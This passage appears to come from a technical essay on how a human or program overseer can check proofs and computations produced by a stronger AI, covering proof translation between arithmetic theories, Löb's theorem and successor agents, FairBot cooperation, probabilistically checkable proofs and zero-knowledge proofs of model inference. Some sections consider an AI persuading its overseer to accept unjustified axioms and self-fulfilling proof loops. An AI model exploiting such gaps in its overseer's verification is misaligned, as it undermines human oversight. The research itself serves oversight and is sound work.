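| Demand a translation into S | Nothing | Polynomial for some pairs of theories, a tower of exponentials for others |
| Prove Con_T(m) in S | Nothing | At least m^ε if T contains S, and exponential in m by direct checking |
| Allow only theories that S polynomially simulates | Nothing | Polynomial in the AI's proof |

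The options that require no new belief all end with an S-proof of the claim itself, so they all take a lot of work if the claim has no short S-proof. If the AI used T because every S-proof is impractically long, the overseer has to accept a new axiom or do without the result.

Adding Con_T to S is a smaller commitment than adding T's axioms, and it is enough for claims that something never happens. But if T is inconsistent, S can prove that it is, so S + Con_T would also be inconsistent and would prove any claim the AI made, true or false. The overseer can cite about a century of use without a known contradiction as evidence that ZFC is consistent, but has no such record for a theory that an AI has just constructed. The overseer may also need to add a new axiom for each further theory, since no consistent theory of this kind proves the consistency of all the others.

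A translation avoids that risk because the overseer checks only an S-proof and can ignore how the AI found it. The difficulty is how much longer the S-proof may be than the original, and *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* (Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama, 2020) gives examples of both extremes. The theory ACA₀ extends Peano arithmetic with sets that arithmetical formulas define. It proves no new statements about numbers, but some of its proofs are shorter by a tower of exponentials, so a few pages in ACA₀ may have no counterpart in Peano arithmetic that anyone could write down. For claims about an agent, replaying its computation limits the length of the S-proof, but this limit is of little use when the replay must cover all 2^n inputs.

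An overseer could allow the theory WKL₀ without this worry. Its base theory, RCA₀, has axioms for computable sets of numbers and allows induction for properties that a program can confirm. WKL₀ adds weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite tree of 0–1 strings has an infinite path. The path may be uncomputable even when a program can compute the tree, so RCA₀ can't prove the lemma. WKL₀ proves a good deal of ordinary mathematics, including Gödel's completeness theorem and the Heine–Borel covering lemma. Yet any WKL₀ proof of a run claim or an all-inputs claim translates into an RCA₀ proof that is at most polynomially longer.

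Many such translations use forcing. Working in S, one partially describes a hypothetical structure that satisfies T's axioms. Each step of the T-proof becomes a statement about every structure that fits the description. For simple enough claims, S can then prove that whatever holds in all of these structures is also true of the actual numbers.

An overseer who accepts a slightly stronger S may be able to let the AI use a much stronger theory. For instance, the non-elementary speedup from Ramsey's theorem for pairs depends on RCA₀* being weak. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues show that over RCA₀, which has more induction, the speedup is at most polynomial for a class of statements that includes run claims and all-inputs claims, even if the AI also uses weak König's lemma. *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ⁰₃-consequences of RT²₂* (2026) extends this result to more complex statements,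 over RCA₀ plus an axiom scheme called collection. Its translator produces one proof that assumes a stronger form of induction and another that assumes this induction fails. One of the assumptions must be true, so the overseer doesn't have to accept either. Kołodziejczyk and Sun also split into cases by whether induction holds.

Restricting the AI in this way gives up any large speedup. If the S-proof is at most polynomially longer than the T-proof, then using T shortens the proof by at most a polynomial factor. The remaining benefit is that a proof may be much easier to find using infinite paths and Ramsey's theorem.

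A guarantee that translations exist can rest on axioms that the overseer doubts. *Lévy–Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (Pakhomov, 2026) adds a powerful scheme to WKL₀. Given any set and any property one can state, the scheme supplies a countable collection of sets that contains the given set. Within that collection, the property holds of exactly the same objects as it does in the full universe. The extended theory proves no run claim or all-inputs claim that RCA₀ can't prove. But the only known proof of this assumes that full second-order arithmetic never proves that a non-halting program halts, which is far more than RCA₀ can establish. An overseer who accepts only RCA₀ could rely on an actual translated proof, but not on the theorem that one exists. The theorem alone also gives no practical bound on the translated proof's length.

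### A better searcher with the same axioms

A more capable AI may accept exactly the same axioms as the overseer and just be better at finding proofs. In that case, it can deliver S-proofs, and the overseer needs none of the options above, which are for systems with stronger axioms.

Complexity theory gives good reason to think the gap in search alone can be very large. A proof system is automatable if some program can find a proof of any provable formula in time polynomial in the length of its shortest proof. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (Arteche, Atserias and colleagues, 2025) reviews the known results. Resolution, a simple system with essentially one rule of inference, is not automatable unless P = NP. Stronger propositional systems such as Extended Frege, which can introduce abbreviations for long formulas, are not automatable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

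Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved the result about Resolution by reducing satisfiability to a search for proofs. For any formula, they construct a second formula that encodes the claim that Resolution has a short refutation of the first. If some assignment satisfies the first formula, Resolution has a short refutation of the second. Otherwise, every Resolution refutation of the second is exponentially long. A program that quickly found short refutations whenever they existed could therefore determine which formulas are satisfiable, and P would equal NP.

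Pakhomov's theorem is a small example of an AI helping with the search for a proof. Pakhomov credits Anthropic's Fable 5 with the idea of building models as long chains of extensions, and he proved the main technical lemma himself. Using the idea required no new axiom that only an AI had reason to believe.

I think the objection is right about most of what an overseer is likely to see, but the comparison of theories still matters. The overseer may be a small program with a deliberately weak theory, while the AI uses all of set theory. The shortest S-proof may also be too long for any searcher to write down. And because of Löb's theorem, sharing axioms isn't enough to let an agent rely on proofs it hasn't seen.

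An AI might also argue that a new axiom is necessary because S has no short proof of the claim. The overseer should be wary of this argument, since S usually can't confirm that no short proof exists. If S were inconsistent, it would have short proofs of everything, so proving in general that S lacks short proofs of Con_T(n) requires proving that S is consistent. Monroe notes that a consistent S can't prove its own consistency. The obstacle arises even with very weak proof systems. For every sufficiently strong theory, including ZFC, Arteche and colleagues construct formulas whose Resolution refutations are all exponentially long, although the theory can't prove that they are even quadratically long. S may be able to rule out proofs up to one particular length by checking them all, but this is seldom practical for the lengths that matter here. The AI's failure to find an S-proof is some evidence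 that none is short, but the strength of that evidence depends on the overseer's reasons to believe that the AI really searched for one.

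## Can an agent trust another reasoner without simulating it?

An agent can rely on another reasoner's results without simulating it by checking a proof of each result. Approving in advance everything the other reasoner will prove is much harder, even if both use the same axioms, because Löb's theorem limits a theory's ability to prove that whatever it proves is true. The theorem can also help two programs that would run forever if they simulated each other, because it sometimes allows a short proof of what both will do.

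### Löb's theorem

Let S be a consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if S proves "if S proves A, then A", then S proves A.

If S proved the quoted implication for Goldbach's conjecture, "if S proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", then by Löb's theorem S would also prove the conjecture itself. This is surprising because the implication only expresses confidence in S and seems to contain no information about primes. If A is 0 = 1, the implication amounts to the claim that S is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

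The proof uses the fact that S can check any S-proof. So whenever S proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in S, and S can prove that this holds in general. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence L that S proves equivalent to "if S proves L, then A".

1. Suppose S proves L. Then S proves "if S proves L, then A", because L is equivalent to that.
2. By replay, S also proves that it proves L. Putting the two together, S proves A.
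3. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves A".
4. By assumption, S proves "if S proves A, then A". So it proves "if S proves L, then A".
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
6. By replay, S proves that it proves L. With step 4, it proves A.

### An agent that builds a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying AI in a 2013 manuscript, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent takes an action only if S proves that the action achieves some goal. Suppose it considers building a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof that it achieves the goal. The natural argument is short:

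1. The successor takes an action only if S proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever S proves is true.
3. So any action the successor takes achieves the goal.

The agent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code, but it cannot prove line 2 in S. By Löb's theorem, S can prove "if S proves that b achieves the goal, then it does" for a particular action b only if S already proves that b achieves the goal. The Löbian obstacle is that, to approve the successor this way, the agent would need such a proof for every action the successor might consider, including the bad ones.

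Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives a simpler case. A machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can't conclude A without checking the proof line by line, although it knows how the check will turn out. Nor can the machine conclude A from its own proof that A is provable. That proof may be short while the proof of A is too long to write down, as with the sentence G about its own proofs.

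Weaver shows that reprogramming the machine to accept "S proves A" wherever it would accept A is not enough. Let A(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in S. S can prove that every instance A(n) has a proof, just as it can for G, since either a finite check succeeds or S proves everything. But S can't prove "for every n, A(n)", because that is equivalent to the consistency of S. So the machine may know that it can prove every instance and still not be permitted to act on the general claim. It also can't act on A if it proves "A is true or S proves A" without knowing which.

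Limiting the length of the successor's proofs gives the finite reflection principles discussed earlier, which S can sometimes prove. But the agent needs a new proof whenever the limit rises.

### Why the agent can't just predict its successor

The obstacle would matter less if the agent could list its successor's actions in advance and check them. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that it usually can't, because an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor (abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and use "Vingean reflection" for reliable reasoning about successors under this constraint. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds a physical limit. An agent is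 part of the world it reasons about, so its models have to fit inside that world.

People do approve systems whose behaviour they can't predict. The online article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they had good reason to think it would play to win because they knew how it searched the tree of possible games. An argument of this kind treats the successor's action as a variable, much as an all-inputs proof treats the input.

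Deep Blue's programmers didn't demand a formal proof that the machine would achieve its goal, so Löb's theorem wasn't an obstacle for them. Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents probably won't base all their behaviour on proofs either. They study proof-based agents because they consider such agents the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

### Successors with weaker theories

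The most direct way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Suppose T₀ is a sound theory, and T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves A, then A" for every sentence A. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can prove that whatever T₄ proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₄.

That successor can approve one that uses T₃, but the sixth agent in the line is left with T₀ and can't approve anyone. Starting with a higher-numbered theory only postpones this. The chain ends even if the theories are labelled with infinite ordinals, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. The successors also become worse at proving things, although the original agent wanted a more capable successor. Each step down removes axioms that the weaker theory can't prove, so by the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem some of the remaining theorems need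 longer proofs, and no computable function bounds the increase in length.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can approve the next and none falls below a fixed strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but notes their "nonstandard flavor".

Too much self-trust is also dangerous. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button on some day, but it doesn't matter which. On the first day, it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. If the agent trusts that whatever its later versions prove is true, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and that it can safely wait. Every later version can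 reason the same way, so the button is never pressed. A fix for the Löbian obstacle therefore has to permit trust in successors without also permitting this argument.

### Acting on claims that are assertible

Weaver changes the condition under which an agent may act and keeps the theory's strength the same. He adds a predicate to S, "assertible", meant to apply to sentences with a perfect rational justification. The axioms let one infer "A is assertible" from A, but not A from "A is assertible". If every instance A(n) is assertible, then so is "for every n, A(n)". A further axiom states that all the main axioms are assertible.

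The extended theory proves that each of its theorems is assertible. The argument goes through a proof line by line, using the facts that the axioms are assertible and that the rule of inference preserves assertibility. The theory also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Neither result violates Gödel's theorem, because the theory can't infer that it is consistent from the assertibility of its consistency.

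Weaver then adds the box rule, under which if A licenses an action, so does "A is assertible". The machine can now act on the assistant's report, because the report shows that A has a proof and is therefore assertible. The rule also covers the case where every instance has a proof and the case of "A is true or S proves A".

One drawback is that the theory can't assume "B or not B" for sentences B that mention assertibility, because it would then prove that a contradiction is assertible. A more important drawback for an overseer is that the box rule programs the machine with a trust it can't justify in its own theory. Whoever installs the rule must believe that S is sound. Weaver proves that if S is sound, no false sentence of ordinary arithmetic is assertible, but consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent,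 but "0 = 1" is assertible in the extended version of this theory.

The box rule covers an assistant that proves theorems. A successor that acts on its own is harder to handle, because the agent has to approve all the successor's future judgements at once. Weaver's solution weakens the goal from G to "it is assertible that it is assertible that ... G", with each agent's version having one layer fewer than its predecessor's. If the number of layers were an ordinary whole number, it would eventually reach zero. Weaver therefore adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms saying that each is one larger than the next. Any finite selection of these axioms is true of some ordinary numbers, so together they can't lead to a contradiction. But no ordinary numbers satisfy all of them, since a sequence of whole numbers can't go down forever, so it is hard to say what an agent has guaranteed when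 it certifies its goal with κ₁ layers. Weaver doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution, and suggests letting the second agent think but not act.

### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

Philosophers and game theorists often describe agents with logics of knowledge and belief instead of theories of arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that Löb's theorem causes trouble there too. It holds in any such logic that has self-referential sentences and in which the agent

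- knows the consequences of what it knows,
- knows every theorem of the logic, and
- knows that it knows whatever it knows (positive introspection).

The standard logic of knowledge also assumes that whatever the agent knows is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every sentence, including the false ones. The standard logic of belief has a similar problem.

Ahrenbach removes positive introspection, the assumption that agents always know what they know. Removing it is plausible for people, who don't always know this. In one of his two logics, an agent believes a claim only if the agent considers it possible that it knows the claim. Löb's theorem no longer follows.

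Richard Montague published a shorter paradox in 1963 that doesn't need positive introspection. Let M be the sentence "the agent does not know M". If the agent knew M, then M would be true and the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know M, which means that M is true. This proves M, and the agent knows every theorem, so it also knows M, which is a contradiction. The argument uses two principles, that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. Both of Ahrenbach's logics keep these principles, so they are inconsistent if they contain M. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humanlike agents must contain such sentences.

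His belief operator avoids the paradox because beliefs can be false. But the agent still can't believe the general rule that whatever it believes is true. Let M now be "the agent does not believe M". An agent that believed "if I believe M, then M is true" would conclude that it doesn't believe M, which is M itself, so it would come to believe M. This is provable in the logic, so the agent also believes that it believes M, and its beliefs contradict each other. Dropping introspection therefore blocks Löb's theorem but doesn't give the agent the trust it needed. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of S can't drop introspection, because introspection follows from S's ability to check proofs.

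### Trust by probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed a theory of such reasoning in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day, a logical inductor assigns every sentence a price between 0 and 1, which can be read as its probability, while a slow theorem prover adds to the list of known theorems. The price is for an imaginary share that pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader whose trades can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

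This requirement leads the inductor to trust long computations before they finish. Suppose a fast program produces an endless list of theorems A₁, A₂, A₃, …, whose proofs may be enormously long. If the price of Aₙ on day n were below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could keep buying those shares and gain at least 0.1 on each once the prover found a proof. The same argument applies to any threshold below 1, so the price of Aₙ on day n must approach 1, however long the proofs take to find.

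Similar results cover the claims an overseer cares about. If a fast program generates an endless list of programs that never halt, then for any computable function f, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0, even if nobody could ever run f(n) steps. The price of the finite consistency statement Con_S(f(n)) tends to 1. The inductor also learns to trust its own later prices. Roughly, given that its future price for A will be above 0.9, its present price for A is at least about 0.9. A consistent theory can't have this sort of confidence in its own future proofs, though the inductor's confidence stops short of certainty.

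However, these guarantees hold only in the limit. The inductor may first be wrong about any finite number of programs, and the theorems give no bound on when the errors stop. An overseer therefore gets no assurance about whether to release a particular successor. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. Heuristic estimators, which don't use a market, raise a similar question of self-trust.

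An agent with good probabilities still needs a way to decide whether to leave its successor alone. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results on this question for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. If the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in one calculation, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it is built. But an agent that has already worked out every future response isn't relying on trust, so the result doesn't respect the Vingean principle.

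The more realistic version chooses one response at a time, so it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. Demski and colleagues prove that if such coordination failures never arise, this agent also has no reason to modify itself. They acknowledge that the result depends mostly on this assumption, which they call "bold and unjustifiable".

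### Checking each modification

An overseer can avoid the Löbian obstacle by requiring a separate proof for every change. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working example, a programming language interpreter that lets programs change how the interpreter works. A person, a language model or a search procedure can propose a change, but the system accepts it only with a Lean proof that everything that worked before still works the same way.

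One change that the gate accepted lets a program multiply numbers by applying the first to the rest, so applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24. Adding 1 and 2 still gives 3. The gate rejected a change that would double every numeric result, because no valid proof for it exists. Programs can change the gate's rules, but only through another gate one level up.

This gate checks the proofs itself, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that "whatever the proposer proves is true". The drawback is that it can't approve a successor once and then leave it alone. This drawback seems small for an interpreter. It would be larger for an AI system that changes itself constantly, or in ways that nobody can specify formally.

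Most current self-improving AI systems don't use proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review its practical descendants and find that they have replaced the proofs with benchmark scores and statistical estimates. These systems avoid the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses to such proofs, but they don't guarantee that a rewrite is beneficial.

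### Two programs that read each other's code

A proof can also work in some cases where simulation can't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard analysis predicts that both will defect.

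Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program might simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's choice. If two such programs meet, each starts a simulation of the other, which starts a simulation of the first, and neither stops. With a time limit, both time out and fall back on whatever default their programmers chose. A program could instead cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but a single extra comment in the opponent's code would then cause it to defect.

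In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studies FairBot_k, a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot_k cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. An opponent can't exploit FairBot_k by defecting while it cooperates, provided the theory it searches for proofs in is consistent and can replay the opponent's run. If the opponent is going to defect, replaying the run proves this, so a consistent theory can't also prove that the opponent will cooperate.

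When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate for all large enough k. This is surprising because each copy seems to be waiting for the other to commit first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both copies to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them got it right at first.

### The bounded version of Löb's theorem

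The ordinary version of Löb's theorem isn't enough here, because it puts no limit on proof length and FairBot stops searching at k symbols. Pudlák's work on finite consistency statements came close to what was needed, but Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* explains that it didn't quite apply because the agents' code often refers to the length of the proofs about them.

Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with itself". The theory S must be able to represent computable functions, write k in about log k symbols and use abbreviations in proofs. Let E(m) be a number of symbols that is enough for S to prove that a sentence has a proof of at most m symbols, whenever such a proof exists. Critch expects E(m) to be roughly proportional to m in practical proof systems. Let f be a computable function that, for every constant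 c, eventually exceeds every constant multiple of E(c log k). If E(m) is proportional to m, f only needs to grow faster than log k.

Suppose S proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. Then, by the theorem, there is a number k̂ such that S proves p(k) for every k above k̂.

The proof follows Löb's, with a count of the symbols used. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Self-reference gives a statement L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

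1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. About log k more symbols turn it into a proof of "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
2. S can prove in E(g(k)) symbols that L(k) has such a proof.
3. Combining the two gives a proof of p(k) with about g(k) + E(g(k)) + log k symbols. For large k, this is less than f(k), so p(k) is true by assumption.
4. S has now proved L(k) for all large k at once, in a proof of some fixed length.
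5. To get L(k) for a particular k, one substitutes that number into the general proof, which adds only about log k symbols. For large k, the result is shorter than g(k). So L(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows.

For FairBot, take f(k) = k. If a proof of at most k symbols shows that FairBot_k cooperates with itself, then FairBot_k finds the proof and cooperates. This can be proved in S for all k from FairBot's code, so the theorem's assumption holds, and FairBot_k cooperates with itself for every k above k̂. The proof it finds has a fixed number of symbols plus about log k, well within the limit, and FairBot_k finds it without simulating the other copy's search.

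Critch extends the result to any two agents, identical or not, as long as each provably cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. Each agent's limit must include an allowance that grows quickly enough with the length of its opponent's code, because the proof has to contain both agents' parameters. Once both parameters are large enough, the agents cooperate, even if their programmers used different languages.

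Löb's theorem blocks the agent with a successor but helps FairBot. In both cases, proving "if this has a proof, then it is true" is as hard as proving the statement itself. FairBot can prove the implication because, under its own code, a proof that it cooperates causes it to cooperate. The agent with a successor can't do the same, because its code doesn't determine whether a proposed action will achieve its goal.

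Self-fulfilling proofs can also produce bad outcomes. Suppose a program opens a safe if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it will do so, and otherwise leaves the safe shut. By the same argument as for FairBot, the program opens it once k is large enough, though an overseer might expect the safe to stay shut because nothing seems to trigger the opening.

### Is the threshold an ordinary number?

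Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected to an early version of Critch's paper. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are also true in nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. An agent reasoning from the axioms can't rule out that it is working in such a model. Stevens worried that k̂ might be one of the extra numbers. The theorem would then not apply to any FairBot that a real computer could run, because every ordinary k would be below k̂.

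The objection misreads the role of k̂. Even in the formula that Stevens quotes, the claim that k̂ exists is outside the claim about what S proves, so it is a statement about S made from outside. k̂ is an ordinary number, found by comparing how fast the functions in the proof grow. FairBot searches ordinary strings of symbols rather than inside a model, and for any ordinary k above k̂ there is an ordinary proof for it to find. The answer therefore doesn't depend on any later revision. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), again presents a bounded form of Löb's theorem and a cooperation result.

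The preprint does have a smaller gap involving nonstandard numbers. The theorem requires f to grow fast enough, but the proof needs S to be able to prove that f does. Let f(k) be 0 if k encodes a contradiction in S, and k otherwise. If S is consistent, f(k) is always k, but S can't prove this. Now let p(k) be "k does not encode a contradiction in S". S proves the theorem's assumption, because either p(k) is true, or f(k) is 0 and no proof is that short. The theorem would then give a proof in S that no number above k̂ encodes a contradiction. Checking the remaining numbers one by one would complete a proof in S of its own consistency, which is impossible. Requiring S to prove the growth condition closes the gap, and FairBot is unaffected because its f(k) is k.

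A more practical worry is the size of k̂, which the preprint doesn't calculate for any actual proof system. FairBot as described has to find its proof by blind search, which is infeasible for all but the shortest proofs. Two real programs would need a much better way to find the proof before they could use it as a basis for cooperating.

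## What changes if the argument may use randomness or interaction?

A checker that makes random choices and questions the prover, the party that ran the computation, can verify a run far too long to replay, with a small chance of being fooled. The prover still has to carry out the whole run and then do extra work to make it checkable. These methods need exact rules for every step. Where a step depends on human judgement, researchers have proposed a debate between two AI systems instead.

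### Spreading an error before looking for it

Reading random lines of an ordinary trace is almost useless. If one line of a 10^15-line trace is wrong, a checker who reads a thousand lines has one chance in 10^12 of finding it, and that one line can change the output. The prover therefore has to rewrite the trace so that a single error shows up nearly everywhere in it.

If a trace has just two values, 3 and 5, exactly one straight line has height 3 at x = 0 and height 5 at x = 1. That line is 2x + 3, and the prover writes down its height at every x from 0 to 100. If the prover changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes 3x + 3, which differs from the correct line everywhere except at x = 0.

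The checker has no honest trace to compare with, so it has to test the encoded values against the program's rules. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, do this in five steps:

1. The prover records every step of the run, along with the time at which the program last used the same memory cell. Any error then makes two records clash. Sorting the records brings clashing ones together, and the prover writes out the sorting too, on a fixed network. The run is correct exactly if every two neighbouring points of the network carry a permitted pair of values.
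2. The prover gives each point of the network m coordinates and finds the low-degree polynomial in m variables that has the right value at every point. It writes down this polynomial's values on a larger grid. If each coordinate can take q values, two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most a fraction d/q of the grid.
3. The checker reads some random entries to test whether the table is close to a low-degree polynomial at all.
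4. Each rule of the program becomes an equation. For example, "this cell holds 0 or 1" becomes c(c − 1) = 0. All the rules hold exactly if the squares of the left-hand sides, added up over the whole network, come to 0.
5. The checker verifies that sum without adding it up, by a method now known as sum-check.

The sum-check step replaces replay, and it works even on very small sums. Let f(x, y) = 2x + y + xy. Its values when x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 0 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Suppose a cheating prover claims the total is 8.

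- The checker asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true answer is 5x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 6x + 1 instead, whose values add up to 8.
- The checker picks a random x between 0 and 100, say 10. The false formula gives 61, while the true one gives 51. The prover now has to defend the claim that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 61.
- The checker asks for f(10, y) as a formula in y. The true answer, 11y + 20, would again expose the lie, so the prover sends 21y + 20.
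- The checker picks a random y, say 7, and computes f(10, 7) itself. It gets 97, but the prover's formula gives 167, so the checker rejects.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the lie goes undetected with probability at most 1/101 in each round, and less than 2% over both. With m variables, the sum has exponentially many terms in m, but the checker needs only m rounds. In the full protocol, the prover writes down the answers to all possible questions in advance, and the checker looks up only the ones it needs. The checker computed the last value itself in the example, but in the full protocol it gets that value from a few entries of the encoded trace.

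### The costs, and who still pays them

For any ε above zero, the prover can encode a valid t-step trace in about t^(1+ε) steps. The checker's running time is a power of log t, with an exponent that grows like 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the encoded trace of a 10^15-step run is about thirty times as long as the run. A smaller ε shortens the encoding but makes the checker slower.

If the trace is valid, the checker always accepts. If no valid trace exists, the checker accepts with probability at most 1%, and ten independent repetitions reduce that to at most 1 in 10^20. The program and its input must also be encoded with an error-correcting code. Otherwise, the prover could give a valid proof about a slightly different program, and the checker would probably miss the difference.

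Babai and colleagues imagined a single reliable PC overseeing a "herd of supercomputers" with untested hardware and software. Only the checker needs to be trustworthy, and the same checker works for every program. They also apply the method to formal proofs, which are a kind of trace. An overseer could use it to check the terabytes of proof that might be needed to show that a stronger theory has no short contradiction. But someone has to write out the proof before anyone can encode it, so the method doesn't help with a proof of 10^100 symbols.

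In *Delegating Computation* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum give a protocol for a server to prove to a client that it ran a program correctly. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and they call it a "muggle" because earlier theory often gave provers unlimited, almost magical computing power. For computations that split well into parallel parts, the client's work is nearly linear in the length of the input. Like the 1991 protocol, this one is safe against a prover with any amount of computing power.

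In any given sound theory, some true claims about runs with free choices have no short written proof. Interaction can also get round this limit. A checker that questions two provers separately, so that neither knows what the other was asked, can verify all such claims in polynomial time, though the provers may need exponential time to find their answers.

### From an encoded trace to a short certificate

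The encoded trace is longer than the original, so it is not yet a short certificate. The checker reads only a tiny part of it, but the prover has to fix all of it before receiving the questions. Otherwise, the prover could fit each entry to the question. To detect this, Babai and colleagues suggest asking a second copy of the prover's program some of the same questions and rejecting if the answers differ.

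Joe Kilian found a way to do this with one prover and a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The prover hashes the entries of the encoded trace in pairs, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint is left, which it sends to the checker as a commitment. To reveal an entry later, the prover sends the entry and the fingerprints along the path to the top. With 2^55 entries and 32-byte fingerprints, a path takes less than two kilobytes. To change an entry after committing, the prover would have to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

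Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) removes the interaction. The prover computes the checker's random questions from the commitment, using a hash function whose outputs behave like coin tosses. The commitment and the answers then form a single certificate that anyone can check later. Its length is polynomial in log t and in the level of security. Micali concludes that every computation has a short certificate of correctness, and that this shortening applies to all theorems, unlike Gödel's speedup, which applies only to some.

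Micali's certificates don't settle whether every long deterministic run has a short proof, because false claims have such certificates too, though they should be too hard to find. A prover could keep changing its encoded trace until the questions computed from it happened to miss every error. Designers therefore use enough checks that this would take an infeasible number of attempts, often about 2^128. Cryptographers call such a certificate a succinct argument rather than a proof because it is only safe against provers with limited computing power.

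An overseer could use a succinct argument to check a claim about all inputs. The prover would run the agent on every n-bit input, confirm that it never does X, and produce one short certificate for the whole search. The overseer would have little work to do, but the prover would still have to run up to t × 2^n steps. With an invariant, neither of them needs the exhaustive search.

### Proofs of neural network inference

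Companies that sell access to a language model could use succinct arguments to prove that a given answer came from the advertised model. Most of these proofs are also zero-knowledge, which means that they don't reveal the model's weights. The published proving times are long even for small models:

| Proof system | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference |
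| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 803 seconds for one pass, plus 986 for commitments |
| Compiler by Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 2,646 seconds per token |
| A 2025 preprint | Llama-3 8B | 150 seconds per token on one processor core |

The first figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the next two from *DiFR* (2025). The last figure is weak evidence because, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the preprint doesn't describe its experimental setup.

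Running such a model once takes well under a second on a graphics processor, so proving is hundreds or thousands of times slower. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model would take 23 days to compute commitments for and 18 days to prove. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a provider can commit to fixed weights once and reuse the commitment, and a transformer can process a finished text in a single pass instead of one pass per token.

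Even so, current proof methods are far too slow to cover a large run by AI agents. At 150 seconds per token, the rate for a model with only 8 billion parameters, one core would take about 600,000 years to prove the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run.

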